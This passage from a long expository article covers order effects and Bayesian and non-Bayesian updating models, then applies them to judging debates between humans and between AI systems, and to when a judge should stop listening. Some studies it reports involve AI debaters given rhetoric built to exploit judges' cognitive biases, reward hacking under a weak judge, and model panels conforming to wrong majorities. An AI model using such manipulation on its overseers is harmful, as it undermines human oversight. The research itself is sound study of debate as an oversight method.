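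Hogarth and Einhorn attribute the recency to what they call a contrast effect. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, explains that the same disconfirming item should have more impact on a larger anchor. In the example, the speech against the claim lowers the judge's belief by 0.48 when she is at 0.80, but would lower it by only 0.12 if she were at 0.20.

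A larger fall from a higher credence can be correct Bayesian updating. A speech with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 lowers a Bayesian judge's credence by 0.30 if she is at 0.80 and by only 0.14 if she is at 0.20, but it divides her odds by 4 in both cases. The judge in the belief-adjustment model makes an error because the same speech changes her odds by a different factor depending on her credence. A speech of strength −0.6 divides her odds by 4 if she is at 0.50, by 8.5 if she is at 0.80 and by 2.9 if she is at 0.20. An experimenter who compares only percentage points could mistake ordinary Bayesian updating for a contrast effect.

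The model also breaks the martingale property. Suppose each speech points to the truth four times in five, and the judge is at 0.80. She should expect a favourable speech with probability 0.68, which would take her to 0.92, and an unfavourable one with probability 0.32, which would take her to 0.32. Her expected credence after the speech is therefore 0.73, so she can predict that her confidence will fall on average.

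These formulas cover what Hogarth and Einhorn call evaluation, in which each item counts for or against a claim. In estimation, each item points to a position on a scale, as when witnesses suggest different sums for damages. Both fit the general form

new opinion = old opinion + w × (s − R),

where w is the weight of the adjustment and R is a reference point. It is the same form as the rule in which a weak defence case makes a juror more confident of guilt. In evaluation, R is 0. In estimation, R is the judge's current opinion, so an item pointing to 0.7 raises a judge at 0.5 and lowers a judge at 0.8.

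### Tests of the model

Experiments have mostly confirmed the recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that the effect occurred when items of evidence conflicted and was larger when their values were further apart, as the product a × b implies. It remained after training meant to help people understand the task.

Practice with feedback doesn't remove the order effect. In three experiments described in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision*, people classified planes as hostile or commercial from two items shown one after the other, the plane's route and its ID. Over many trials, they learned how well each item predicted the answer. Their beliefs still showed recency, meaning that the later item had more influence, including when one item was a better predictor than the other.

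Accountants have used the model so much that *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews only their studies. Auditors are a useful test because their job is to revise an opinion as documents come in. According to a research-grant summary on Grantome, a database of grants, earlier studies found that auditors show recency and attend more to negative evidence than to positive.

The model shows how these two tendencies could interact. Suppose an auditor is fully sensitive to bad news but only half as sensitive to good news (α = 1, β = 0.5). If she starts at 0.50 and hears the same two items, she ends at 0.26 when the bad news comes last and 0.44 when it comes first. The order effect is half as large as before, but she ends below 0.50 in both cases. A sceptical judge like this would seem less affected by order but would be more biased against the claim.

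### When going first is better

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency only under some conditions. Their predictions for a mixture of favourable and unfavourable evidence depend on how many items there are, how complex each item is, and when the judge has to respond.

| Series | Items | One judgment at the end | A judgment after every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to about a dozen) | Simple | Primacy | Recency |
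| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple or complex | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

A judge who has to respond after every item adjusts her belief each time, and the contrast effect then favours the last speaker. If she responds only once and the items are simple, she can keep an early impression as her anchor and make a single adjustment for everything else, which is usually too small. If the items are complex, she can't hold them all in mind, so she adjusts as she goes along even without being asked to. In a long series she gets tired, or feels she has made up her mind, and becomes less sensitive to new evidence.

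Declining sensitivity can reverse the result of the earlier example. If the judge's sensitivity halves by the second speech, she ends at 0.56 when the favourable speech comes first and at 0.44 when it comes last. If it falls to about five-eighths of its original level, the two tendencies cancel and the order makes no difference. An experiment that finds no order effect therefore does not prove that people follow Bayes' rule.

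The results from Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors partly match the table, since only those who reported after every item showed recency. In the simplest version of the model, judging a set of items together should not remove recency. Four prosecution items of strength 0.3 each move belief 76% of the way to 1 (1 − 0.7⁴), and a single set of strength 0.76 does the same. The jurors who judged whole sets must have departed from this model, perhaps by treating a set as weaker than its items combined or by fitting its contents into one story.

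It is hard to know which row of the table applies to a debate, because four speeches make a short series, but each may contain ten points, and the judge may or may not reconsider after each one. With long speeches the model would predict recency, and with one-sentence speeches and a single verdict it would predict primacy. Researchers should decide which kind of debate they have before seeing the results, because otherwise they can make the model fit either result.

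### Averaging instead of adding

In estimation mode, the judge forms something like an average. The psychologist Norman Anderson found that averaging describes many human judgments, from impressions of a stranger's character to ratings of evidence. His rule gives a value and a weight to each item, including the judge's neutral starting impression. The weights add up to 1, and the judgment is the weighted sum of the values.

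Two independent arguments that would each take an undecided judge to a probability of 0.80 should together take her to 0.94. A judge who averages them stays at or below 0.80, because an average can't be more extreme than the most extreme item in it.

Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, argues that people can behave as if they were averaging without calculating an average. A person who gets items one at a time only has to notice whether each new item is stronger or weaker than her current opinion and move some way towards it. This predicts that a judge who hears a strong argument for a claim and then a weak one for the same claim will lower her credence after the second, a mistake that a merely cautious Bayesian would not make.

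Lopes tested the prediction on students playing machinists. In one experiment, 39 students had to decide which of two repairs a milling machine needed. One fault made about 75% of the machine's parts too large, and the other made about 75% too small. The students saw a sample of ten parts, moved an arrow on a scale to show what they believed, then saw a second sample from the same machine and revised their rating.

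Each large part in such a sample triples the odds of the "too large" fault, and each small part divides them by three. Nine large parts and one small one therefore give odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. The students' first ratings were close to the proportion of large parts, so they rated this sample at about 0.9. If the next sample has six large parts and four small ones, the odds should rise ninefold. Someone who moves halfway from 0.9 towards 0.6 instead lowers their rating to 0.75. Lopes reports that students made errors in this direction, as the adjustment strategy predicts, and also showed a strong recency effect.

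To count a revision as an error, the experimenter has to know which hypothesis the person thought the evidence supported. In Lopes's other experiment, 41 students judged whether a machine was working, making large and small parts equally often, or broken, making 75% of its parts too large. A sample with three large parts and seven small favours the working machine by about 38 to 1, while an even sample favours it by only about 4 to 1. But 23 students rated the even sample as the stronger evidence, apparently because it looked more like what a working machine produces. Lopes therefore had to test the students in separate groups, according to how they judged the samples.

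If judges average the evidence they hear, a debater would also have a reason to add irrelevant material, since it could weaken an opponent's strong case without answering it. Lopes cites experiments by Shanteau in 1975 and by Troutman and Shanteau in 1977, in which evidence that favoured neither side moved people's judgments back towards neutral. Under Bayes' rule, that evidence should not have changed their judgments.

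Lopes also describes a possible remedy. In a 1977 experiment by Eils, Seaver and Edwards, some people rated their average certainty over a set of samples and others rated their total certainty. Totals calculated from the averages were closer to Bayes' rule than the totals people gave directly, though slightly too extreme. A debate judge could likewise rate each speech separately and let someone else calculate the total.

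Whether averaging produces recency depends on how the size of the judge's steps changes from speech to speech. A judge gives her starting opinion and all four speeches equal weight if she moves halfway towards the first speech, a third of the way towards the second, a quarter towards the third and a fifth towards the fourth. If she moves halfway every time, the fourth speech has a weight of 0.5 and the first only 0.06. If her steps shrink faster than in the equal-weight case, the first speech has too much weight.

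### A Bayesian judge with a leak

Another model uses Bayes' rule but gives evidence less weight as it gets older. Before adding each new weight of evidence, the judge multiplies her existing log-odds by a retention rate below 1. With a rate of 0.8, the opening speech of a four-turn debate has only 0.8³, or 51%, of its original weight by the end. Using the weights from the earlier four-turn debate (+2, −1.58, +1 and −1 bits), her log-odds after each turn are 2.00, 0.02, 1.01 and −0.19, and her final credence is 0.47. A judge who forgot nothing would end above 0.5, at 0.57.

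The table applies four rules to this debate. In the belief-adjustment and averaging rows, each speech has the strength or value that would, on its own, bring an undecided Bayesian judge to the right credence.

| Rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | End, if the speeches come in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Belief adjustment, full sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
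| Averaging, halfway each time | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Leaky Bayes, 80% retention | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

All three alternatives favour the last speaker, so finding recency in an experiment doesn't tell us which of them people use, but they differ in other ways. A leaky judge doesn't become less confident merely because a supporting speech is weaker than her present opinion. She drifts towards 0.50 only when her existing log-odds lose more than the speech adds. Her confidence also has a limit. If she hears one-bit arguments for the claim for ever, her log-odds approach 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 bits, a credence of 0.97, whereas a Bayesian would approach certainty.

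Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, tested the leaky rule in two online studies. Their version is

new log-odds = ω₁ × old log-odds + ω₂ × weight of the new evidence,

where ω₁ is the retention rate and ω₂ allows for people who over- or underrate all evidence. Participants saw beads from a hidden box that contained mostly blue or mostly green beads, in a ratio of 51:49, 60:40 or 90:10. They gave a probability before the first bead and after each of eight beads, and the payment scheme rewarded honest answers. The researchers arranged the beads in pairs of mirror-image sequences, so the total evidence was the same and only its order differed.

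The 151 people in the first study gave the correct box a higher final probability when the beads that favoured it came late. The difference grew as the beads became more unevenly spread between the two halves of the sequence. People also changed their estimates less after a bead that agreed with what they already believed, as the leaky rule predicts. Both results held in a second study with a main sample of 91.

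Most people's retention rates were above 0.75, and some people had rates above 1, which means they gave old evidence too much weight. The simulations used a rate of 0.88, at which the judge in the four-turn debate would end at 0.50. Losing old evidence at this rate can decide a close debate but not a one-sided one.

The beads people had already seen stayed on the screen, so they didn't need to remember them. Their own earlier conclusions seem to have faded instead. Ashinoff and colleagues tested two explanations for this recency effect. People may have suspected that the hidden box could change partway through, which would make old beads less relevant. Or they may have had only a vague sense of their previous belief and sensibly relied on it less. The data partly supported the second explanation. If it is right, good notes on the arguments may not prevent recency, and a judge might do better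 to write down her credence as well.

### Delays between the speeches and before the verdict

A leaky judge always gives the last speech too much weight, however long she waits before deciding, because waiting shrinks the effect of every speech by the same proportion. But Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that, in real people, a delay can give the first speech more weight instead.

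In one experiment, students read a shortened transcript of a civil trial, with all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another. They read the blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinions either right after the second block or a week later. Students who read the blocks a week apart and judged immediately favoured the side they had read last. Those who read them back to back and judged a week later favoured the side they had read first. The other two conditions showed no clear effect.

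Miller and Campbell explained this with the known pattern of forgetting, which is fast at first and then slows down. They assumed that whatever comes first makes a slightly deeper impression. With a week between the blocks, the first has faded and the second is fresh, so the second has more influence. If the student reads both together and judges right away, the first has faded just enough to cancel its advantage. A week later, the difference in their age hardly matters, so the first block's deeper impression gives it more influence.

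In a trial, an adjournment between the two cases should therefore help the side that speaks second, and a long wait before deliberation should help the side that speaks first. People who judge written debates between AI systems usually read everything in one sitting and answer at once. Miller and Campbell found no reliable order effect when there was no delay between the two sides or before the verdict.

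### Judges who are not affected by order

A minority of people can produce an order effect in the average. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) gave participants four signals about an unknown state and asked for a probability after each one. The signals were right 60% of the time for some participants and 80% for others. In the key sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted, and Sarnoff varied the position of the conflicting signal. A participant who starts at 0.50 should end at 0.69 with the 60% signals and 0.94 with the 80% signals, wherever the conflicting signal falls.

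The order of the signals strongly affected only a quarter to a third of participants. Their final beliefs were between 25.3 and 56.9 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and they often ended up favouring the wrong state. If the conflicting signal came earlier, its exact position hardly mattered. The majority of participants showed almost no order effect.

If 30% of judges had a gap of 40 points and the rest had none, the mean gap would be 12 points, which describes neither group. The finding also matters for debates because the speakers alternate, so almost every speech conflicts with the one before. A judge who overreacts to conflict will shift too far after each speech and end up siding with the last speaker, while another judge may not be affected at all.

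Sarnoff also tested whether a judge's last credence contains everything she needs from the past, as Bayes' rule, the leaky rule and step-by-step belief adjustment all assume. If so, someone who reached 0.70 by watching signals should react to the next signal the same way as someone told to start at 0.70. The same participants did both tasks. Their beliefs were up to 15 points more extreme when they had watched the sequence themselves, about the effect of one additional signal.

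People seem to have considered the signals as a group. Two signals for one state and one against it are worth exactly as much as a single signal for it, but participants became more confident as the number of signals grew. Even after Sarnoff allowed for different starting beliefs, participants' beliefs were 4 to 10 points higher in the second half of a sequence than in the first for equivalent evidence. This is a serious problem for any model that carries forward only one number. It may be a smaller problem in real debates, where nobody can count identical signals, although a judge who tallies points on a flow sheet does something similar.

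### A quantum account

Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer proposed a more radical explanation in *A Quantum Probability Account of Order Effects in Inference* (2011). They used the mathematics of quantum theory without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In quantum probability, unlike ordinary probability, the chance that two things are both true can depend on which one you consider first.

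In this model, the judge's state of mind is an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer is a line through the arrow's starting point. The probability that she gives an answer is the square of the length of the arrow's projection onto that line. Giving the answer turns the arrow to lie along the line, which changes the probabilities for her next answer. Suppose the arrow points at 0 degrees, answer A is at 30 degrees and answer B is at 60. The probability that she accepts A and then B is cos²30° × cos²30°, or 0.56, while the probability that she accepts B and then A is cos²60° × cos²30°, or 0.19.

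On a flat sheet of paper, an arrow that has moved to B's line keeps no trace of having been at A, so only the last answer would matter. Trueblood and Busemeyer use a four-dimensional space, which preserves part of the earlier evidence. When the defence begins to speak, the judge turns from the prosecution's point of view to the defence's, and the researchers fit the size of this turn to the data.

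Trueblood and Busemeyer applied their quantum model to medical diagnoses and mock-jury decisions. In one jury experiment, both the quantum model and a version of the belief-adjustment model that adds up evidence fit the data well. In another experiment, with extreme evidence, the adding model had difficulties that the quantum model did not. Trueblood and Busemeyer argue that the belief-adjustment model simply assumes order effects, whereas in the quantum model they follow from the axioms.

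Critics reply that ordinary probability can also produce order effects. Moreira's *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* treats each question as a small experiment in which people consult their own beliefs. If they think the answers to two questions are correlated, answering one changes how they answer the other. A Bayesian can also treat the order itself as evidence, because a second speaker who ignores a point had the chance to answer it. An order effect alone is therefore no reason to adopt quantum probability. The quantum model must predict the size of order effects in new cases, with its angles fixed in advance, before it can offer a debate organiser anything the simpler models can't.

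### First speakers in debates between AI systems

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, reports the largest difference between first and second speakers in recent research on AI debate. In the study, 369 people each judged one debate between two language models about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Over six turns, each side set the scene, argued its case, then replied to the other. The judges never saw the original story. They read the turns in order, chose a side once at the end, and earned an extra 50 cents if they were right.

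Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 judges who read debates in which the researchers had not altered either side's style of argument, the figures were 75% and 32%. The first speaker won 71% of the votes in these debates, even though the other side spoke last. This looks like a primacy effect, which the belief-adjustment model predicts for a short series of simple items with one judgment at the end. The story model is another possible explanation, since the first speaker gave these judges their first account of what had happened.

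The difference could also come from the stories. There were only four, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing different stories, which were not equally hard. Among the judges who explained their decisions, accuracy by story was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. The correct side spoke first in the easiest story, about a missing quarterback.

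There are six ways to choose which two of the four stories have the correct side speak first. If order had no effect and each story kept its accuracy, speaking first would still appear to help the correct side by at least 14 points in two of those six arrangements, and to hurt it by at least 14 in another two. Liu and colleagues write that their balanced design avoids confounding, and they report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference. But that calculation treats the 369 judges as independent tests of order, when the order changed only from story to story. Writing every debate in both orders would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

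Some of the first speakers' success may reflect a tempting wrong answer. The researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had most often blamed. Overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than chance, and the judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. Experience judging debates did not make people more accurate.

The judges' explanations also suggest that the choice of evidence mattered more in some stories than in others. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence chose correctly, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. The decisive clue was high-heel marks in the carpet. Several of the judges who chose incorrectly had focused on a colonel's large pockets. In the quarterback story, relying on physical evidence gave no such advantage.

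The experiment's main result was that votes moved towards a side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) when the researchers gave that side rhetoric designed to exploit judges' biases. This estimate is more reliable than the one for order, because the researchers altered each side in turn in every story. However, they kept an altered debate only if it had moved at least one of six language models towards the altered side and none away from it, so the average effect of rhetoric not screened this way may be smaller.

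## When a judge should stop listening

A judge who adds up evidence in log-odds can decide in advance how much is enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a way to do this in the 1940s. The judge sets an upper and a lower boundary for the running total. She accepts the claim if the total reaches the upper boundary, rejects it if the total reaches the lower one, and otherwise asks for more evidence.

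Suppose she is willing to accept 5% of false claims and reject 5% of true ones. The upper boundary is then 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1 (about 4.25 bits), and the lower boundary is −4.25 bits. If she began undecided, she stops at a credence of about 0.95 or 0.05.

This works because each possible debate that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim is true, the probabilities of these debates add up to at most 1, so if it is false they add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The same argument limits the errors at the lower boundary.

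How long this takes depends on how informative the speeches are. If each speech points to the truth four times in five, it gives 2 bits of evidence, and the judge stops when one side leads by three speeches. That takes about five speeches on average. If each points to the truth only three times in five, she needs a lead of eight, which takes about 37 speeches on average. If she fixed the number of speeches in advance, she would need about 65 of these weaker ones to get her error rate down to 5%. As Morandi (2026) notes in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Wald showed that no test with the same error rates as the lead-based rule needs less evidence on average.

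The boundaries apply only to the evidence, not to the judge's starting credence. A judge who starts at 0.2 reaches only 0.83 after hearing 4.25 bits in favour of the claim. She needs 6.25 bits in favour to reach 0.95, but only 2.25 bits against to fall to 0.05.

### Why speeches don't fit Wald's test

Wald's test suits a factory inspector who measures randomly chosen parts one at a time. But partisans choose the speeches that a debate judge hears. If she takes them at face value, a good opening speech may count as 20-to-1 evidence for its side, and she would stop listening before the other side had spoken.

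The speeches also depend on each other, and a judge who counts repetitions as new evidence can reach a stopping boundary from a single repeated argument. Milder dependence is less harmful. Morandi simulated a test with a nominal error rate of 5%. The actual rates were below 2% when successive observations were independent and about 7% when their correlation was 0.6.

The hardest problem is that a reply can undo an argument. A part that measured 10 millimetres is still 10 millimetres after the next part is measured, but a 5-bit argument may be worth nothing after the reply. A total above the boundary therefore means little until the opponent has had a chance to respond. A speaker who knows where the boundary is also has a reason to exaggerate, because once the judge crosses it and stops listening, nobody can correct the exaggeration.

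The limit on errors would still hold if the judge could work out the right likelihood ratio for each speech, given who was speaking and everything said before. The proof requires only that the total ratio be correct. But Wald's result that this stopping rule needs the least evidence assumes independent observations of the same kind, so it doesn't apply to debates.

### When the speakers decide how long to go on

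In *The War of Information* (2012), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer let the speakers decide when to stop. Two parties with opposing interests supply information to a voter, who picks the side that looks better when the information stops. The information is honest but costs money. The party that is ahead has no reason to pay for more, so the party that is behind pays until it either takes the lead or gives up.

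Suppose the voter's credence starts at 0.5, and one party gives up if it falls to 0.2 while the other gives up if it rises to 0.8. She ends at one of these two points and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose the first party gives up at 0.4 but the second holds out until 0.9. By the martingale property, the voter's average final credence must still be 0.5, so she ends at 0.9 20% of the time and at 0.4 the other 80%. She is right only 66% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), so the second party's greater persistence doesn't make up for the first party giving up sooner.

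Gul and Pesendorfer find that raising one party's costs makes that party supply less information and its opponent supply more. Because the voter needs information from both, she can sometimes gain if the party with the advantage has to pay more. They also consider a party that knows the truth. Its willingness to keep paying is then itself evidence, since it would be less willing if it knew the facts were against it.

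Irving and colleagues' proposal that a debate should last until one agent resigns has the same structure, except that another speech takes an AI debater almost no effort, so it may never resign. In pilot debates at New York University, Michael and colleagues let human debaters continue until both agreed to end, but the debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the source. Debaters could also get drawn into arguing the same points repeatedly. The researchers therefore let the judge decide when to end the debate.

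### The New York University debates

The main experiment ran from February to August 2023 and produced an early collection of debates with the judge's credence recorded after every round. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, both debated and judged. They debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, although everyone with unlimited time got them right.

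The judge gave a starting credence, which was between 0.45 and 0.55 in 91% of the debates. The debaters wrote their opening speeches simultaneously and took turns after that. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of quotations that the software certified as genuine. After each round, the judge wrote comments or questions and gave a new credence, all of which the debaters could see. She then chose whether to continue.

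Her score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is her final credence in the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. This is the logarithmic score minus a penalty that gives her a reason to stop.

A simple stopping rule follows from this formula. If the judge stops at a credence of p, she expects to score

p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a judge's score is the base-2 log of the probability she gives the correct answer, the score she expects is minus her uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. An undecided judge has 1 bit of uncertainty, a judge at 0.9 has 0.47, and a judge at 0.99 has 0.08. Suppose one more round subtracts 0.05 from her score. The round is worth hearing if she expects it to reduce her uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits. At 0.995 she has less than 0.05 bits left, so even a round that settled the question would add less to her score than it subtracts.

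Michael and colleagues chose the penalty by reasoning that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if her confidence rose by only 2 percentage points. But a rational judge can't expect her confidence to rise, because of the martingale property. Another round is valuable because it may move her in either direction. If she is equally likely to end it at 97.5% or 82.5%, her average credence stays at 90%, but her uncertainty falls by 0.05 bits on average, just enough to offset the penalty. A judge at 50% would need to expect larger moves, to about 63% or 37%.

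Under this rule, the judge considers only the next round, so she may stop too soon. Suppose each round points to the truth four times in five and her belief is at 0.973. She expects another round to reduce her uncertainty by only 0.03 bits, so she stops under the rule. But there is about a one-in-five chance that the round would bring her belief back to 0.9, where further rounds are worth hearing. If she takes that possibility into account, she should continue.

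### What the judges gained from each round

The researchers used the same kind of questions with human advisers in consultancy and with GPT-4 as debater or adviser. All the judges were human.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge right | Rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
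| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

The bits gained per round are the rise in the logarithm of the judge's credence in the right answer, divided by the number of rounds. Only in human debates was the average gain larger than the penalty of 0.05 per round. In the other three settings, judges would have scored better by giving a credence of 0.5 at the start and stopping, for a score of −1. The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

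Judges in consultancy were right 74% of the time but gained almost nothing per round because they were overconfident, and confident mistakes sharply lower a logarithmic score. If they had always assigned a probability of 0.74 to their chosen answer, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for length. Their actual average before that penalty was about −1.04.

Judges were better calibrated in human debates, where they were somewhat underconfident below 90%. Above 90% they were overconfident, as in every other setting. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average, but would score −0.53 by saying 88%. That difference is larger than the penalty for five extra rounds.

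Overconfidence also makes a judge stop listening too early. A judge whose credence is 0.99 thinks she can gain at most 0.08 bits by listening further, but if her credence ought to be 0.88, she could gain up to 0.53 bits.

### Stopping after one round or after a change of mind

Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each wrong verdict. In 25% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, she had stopped immediately after changing which answer she favoured. The percentages fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so these are about six and two debates, respectively. The more common causes were that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46%) and that the judge had missed a clear argument (38%). A wrong verdict could have several causes.

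The opening speeches were simultaneous, so a judge who stopped after one round had heard no replies. Stopping after a later round that changed her mind is a similar mistake. If the second speaker's last speech changed her mind, the first speaker never got to answer it. If the first speaker changed her mind, the second speaker spoke afterwards, but without knowing which point had convinced her.

One published transcript shows how much this can matter. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted a scapegoat, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge gave the right answer a probability of 0.5 at the start and 0.3 after the opening speeches, partly because she thought the honest debater's evidence had not mentioned arms. He replied that it had, and she went up to 0.6. She then asked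 both sides for more of the text. The honest debater pointed out that the scene his opponent relied on came before Pashkov betrayed the Cubans, and quoted a passage in which Pashkov planted their invoice in a stolen car, after which she finished at 0.99.

The judge in that debate would have been wrong if she had stopped after the first round, and right but unsure if she had stopped as soon as she changed her mind. Michael and colleagues picked the transcript as an example of a debate that worked, so it isn't evidence of how often an extra round helps.

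The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind, or increasing the reward for being right. The compulsory round seems the better choice, because the scoring rule already gave judges a reason to continue and they often stopped anyway. The researchers suspect they had not accounted for the time and effort another round took. Judges were paid by the hour, so their score affected only a leaderboard.

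Even so, the extra round would have raised accuracy from 84% to at most 90%, and only if it had corrected all eight of these errors without spoiling any correct verdicts. The error analysis also covers only wrong verdicts. If judges stopped after one round just as often when they were right, stopping early may not have caused the errors. The extra round can also change the judge's mind again, which would require another round, so the rule needs a limit on the number of rounds.

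The rule also guarantees only another round, which the debaters may use for something else. It would help if the judge had to write down the reason for her verdict before the round began, and the losing side had to answer that reason. The debaters shouldn't know that the round is the last, or the final speaker won't have to worry about a reply.

### Experiments with longer and shorter debates

The New York University data can't show whether longer debates make judges more accurate, because the judges chose the length. They presumably continued when a question was hard, so they could be wrong more often after long debates even if every round helped. The experimenter has to set the length to avoid this problem.

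Khan and colleagues did so with language models as judges, on 400 questions about the same kind of stories. They ran debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The model judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate when it judged longer debates, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. In consultancy, however, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. They suggest that a judge who asks more questions becomes less inclined to go along with the adviser. They think longer debates failed to help partly because the honest debater often picked poor quotations.

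Kenton and colleagues cut their debates and consultancies from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. Their tasks also included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, so the result isn't limited to stories. They noted that the result might change if debaters were trained, since models could learn to use later rounds to attack what the opponent had said.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that when a judge should stop listening depends on how the debate is arranged. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge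 checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained the speakers, using a judge model's verdicts as the reward. With a deliberately weakened judge, training worked best when the first speaker could reply to the critic, less well when the debate ended with the critic, and worst with no critic. The model trained with the weakened judge and a reply became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply.

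This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that long debates hurt a weak judge. But their debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Going from one speech to three also lets the judge hear an objection and its answer, which is different from hearing three more rounds of familiar arguments. These experiments give no evidence that a sixth round helps much.

### Automatic stopping for panels of language models

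Researchers have also built automatic stopping rules, mostly for a different kind of debate in which several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. No model has to defend a particular side, and the final answer is usually settled by a vote. The rules are meant to save computation by ending the debate when more discussion would change nothing.

Fixed limits on the number of rounds give mixed results. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tried one to five rounds with a pair of models and got the best final accuracy, 79.7%, after one. With more rounds, one of the models sometimes got stuck in a loop. In a pilot on 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that panels of three improved until about the fourth round, and that agreement within the panels levelled off at about the same time.

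Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, stop the debate when the results change little between rounds. They use seven copies of a model and, after each round, count how many gave the right verdict on each question. They then fit a cumulative curve to these counts across the whole dataset. The debate ends when the largest gap between this curve and the previous round's stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Debates ended after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was never much more than one percentage point below that of a full ten rounds.

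However, the rule needs the answer key to count the right verdicts, and it picks one stopping time for a whole dataset, so it can't be used to decide when the judge of a single debate should stop. Stable results can also be bad. On the BIG-Bench reasoning questions, seven copies of Llama 3.1 8B were right 81.8% of the time by simple majority vote and 74.0% after ten rounds of debate. The rule correctly detected that the answers had stopped changing and ended the debate after seven rounds, at 73.7%, but accuracy was highest before the debate began. On another dataset, the panels mostly ended with either all seven models right or all seven wrong.

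Agreement among judges is an unreliable sign that they are right. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) followed a panel of model judges through several rounds of debate. Among the six judges whose responses could be read most reliably, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 55.4% before the debate to 95.3% after one round. Accuracy in the full panel hardly changed. Of the judges who switched, 96.3% moved towards the majority they had been shown. By the end, every wrong decision was unanimous, so disagreement no longer helped to identify mistakes.

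The arguments contributed little to the increase in unanimity. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them anyone else's view produced about 80% of it, and showing them only the others' verdicts brought this to about 92%. A rule that stops at agreement would end these debates after one round, when the judges agreed more but were barely more accurate.

Morandi uses a version of Wald's test to try to measure whether a panel's agreement is evidence that it is right. After each round, a language model rates how closely the panel agrees, from 0 to 1. He first collects these ratings on 40 questions with known answers and compares the ratings of panels that end up right with those of panels that end up wrong. The likelihood ratio for each new rating is the ratio of its probabilities in the two groups. The debate stops at the 19-to-1 boundaries or after eight rounds.

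He tried it with a panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On arithmetic problems, the average rating was 0.85 when the panel ended up right and 0.38 when it ended up wrong. The test nearly always stopped after one round, with 97% accuracy, compared with 99% for five rounds. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average rating was 0.93 when the panel was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. Agreement was no evidence that the panel was right, so the total hardly moved, and the test ran to its limit on 99.5% of the questions.

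Morandi regards this as a useful warning that the ratings are uninformative. But the test didn't improve on a simple vote without debate, which was right 99.0% of the time on the arithmetic and 94.4% on the exam questions. The vote also cost less than any of the alternatives. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

Accuracy may depend on how the final answer is chosen as well as on when the debate stops. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to decide both when to stop and which answer to accept. With Llama 3.1 8B as the debaters, the model got 35.8% of a set of mathematics problems right. Accuracy was 29.4% when the model decided only when to stop and the panel voted on the answer, and 28.0% when the model chose the answer after a fixed three rounds.

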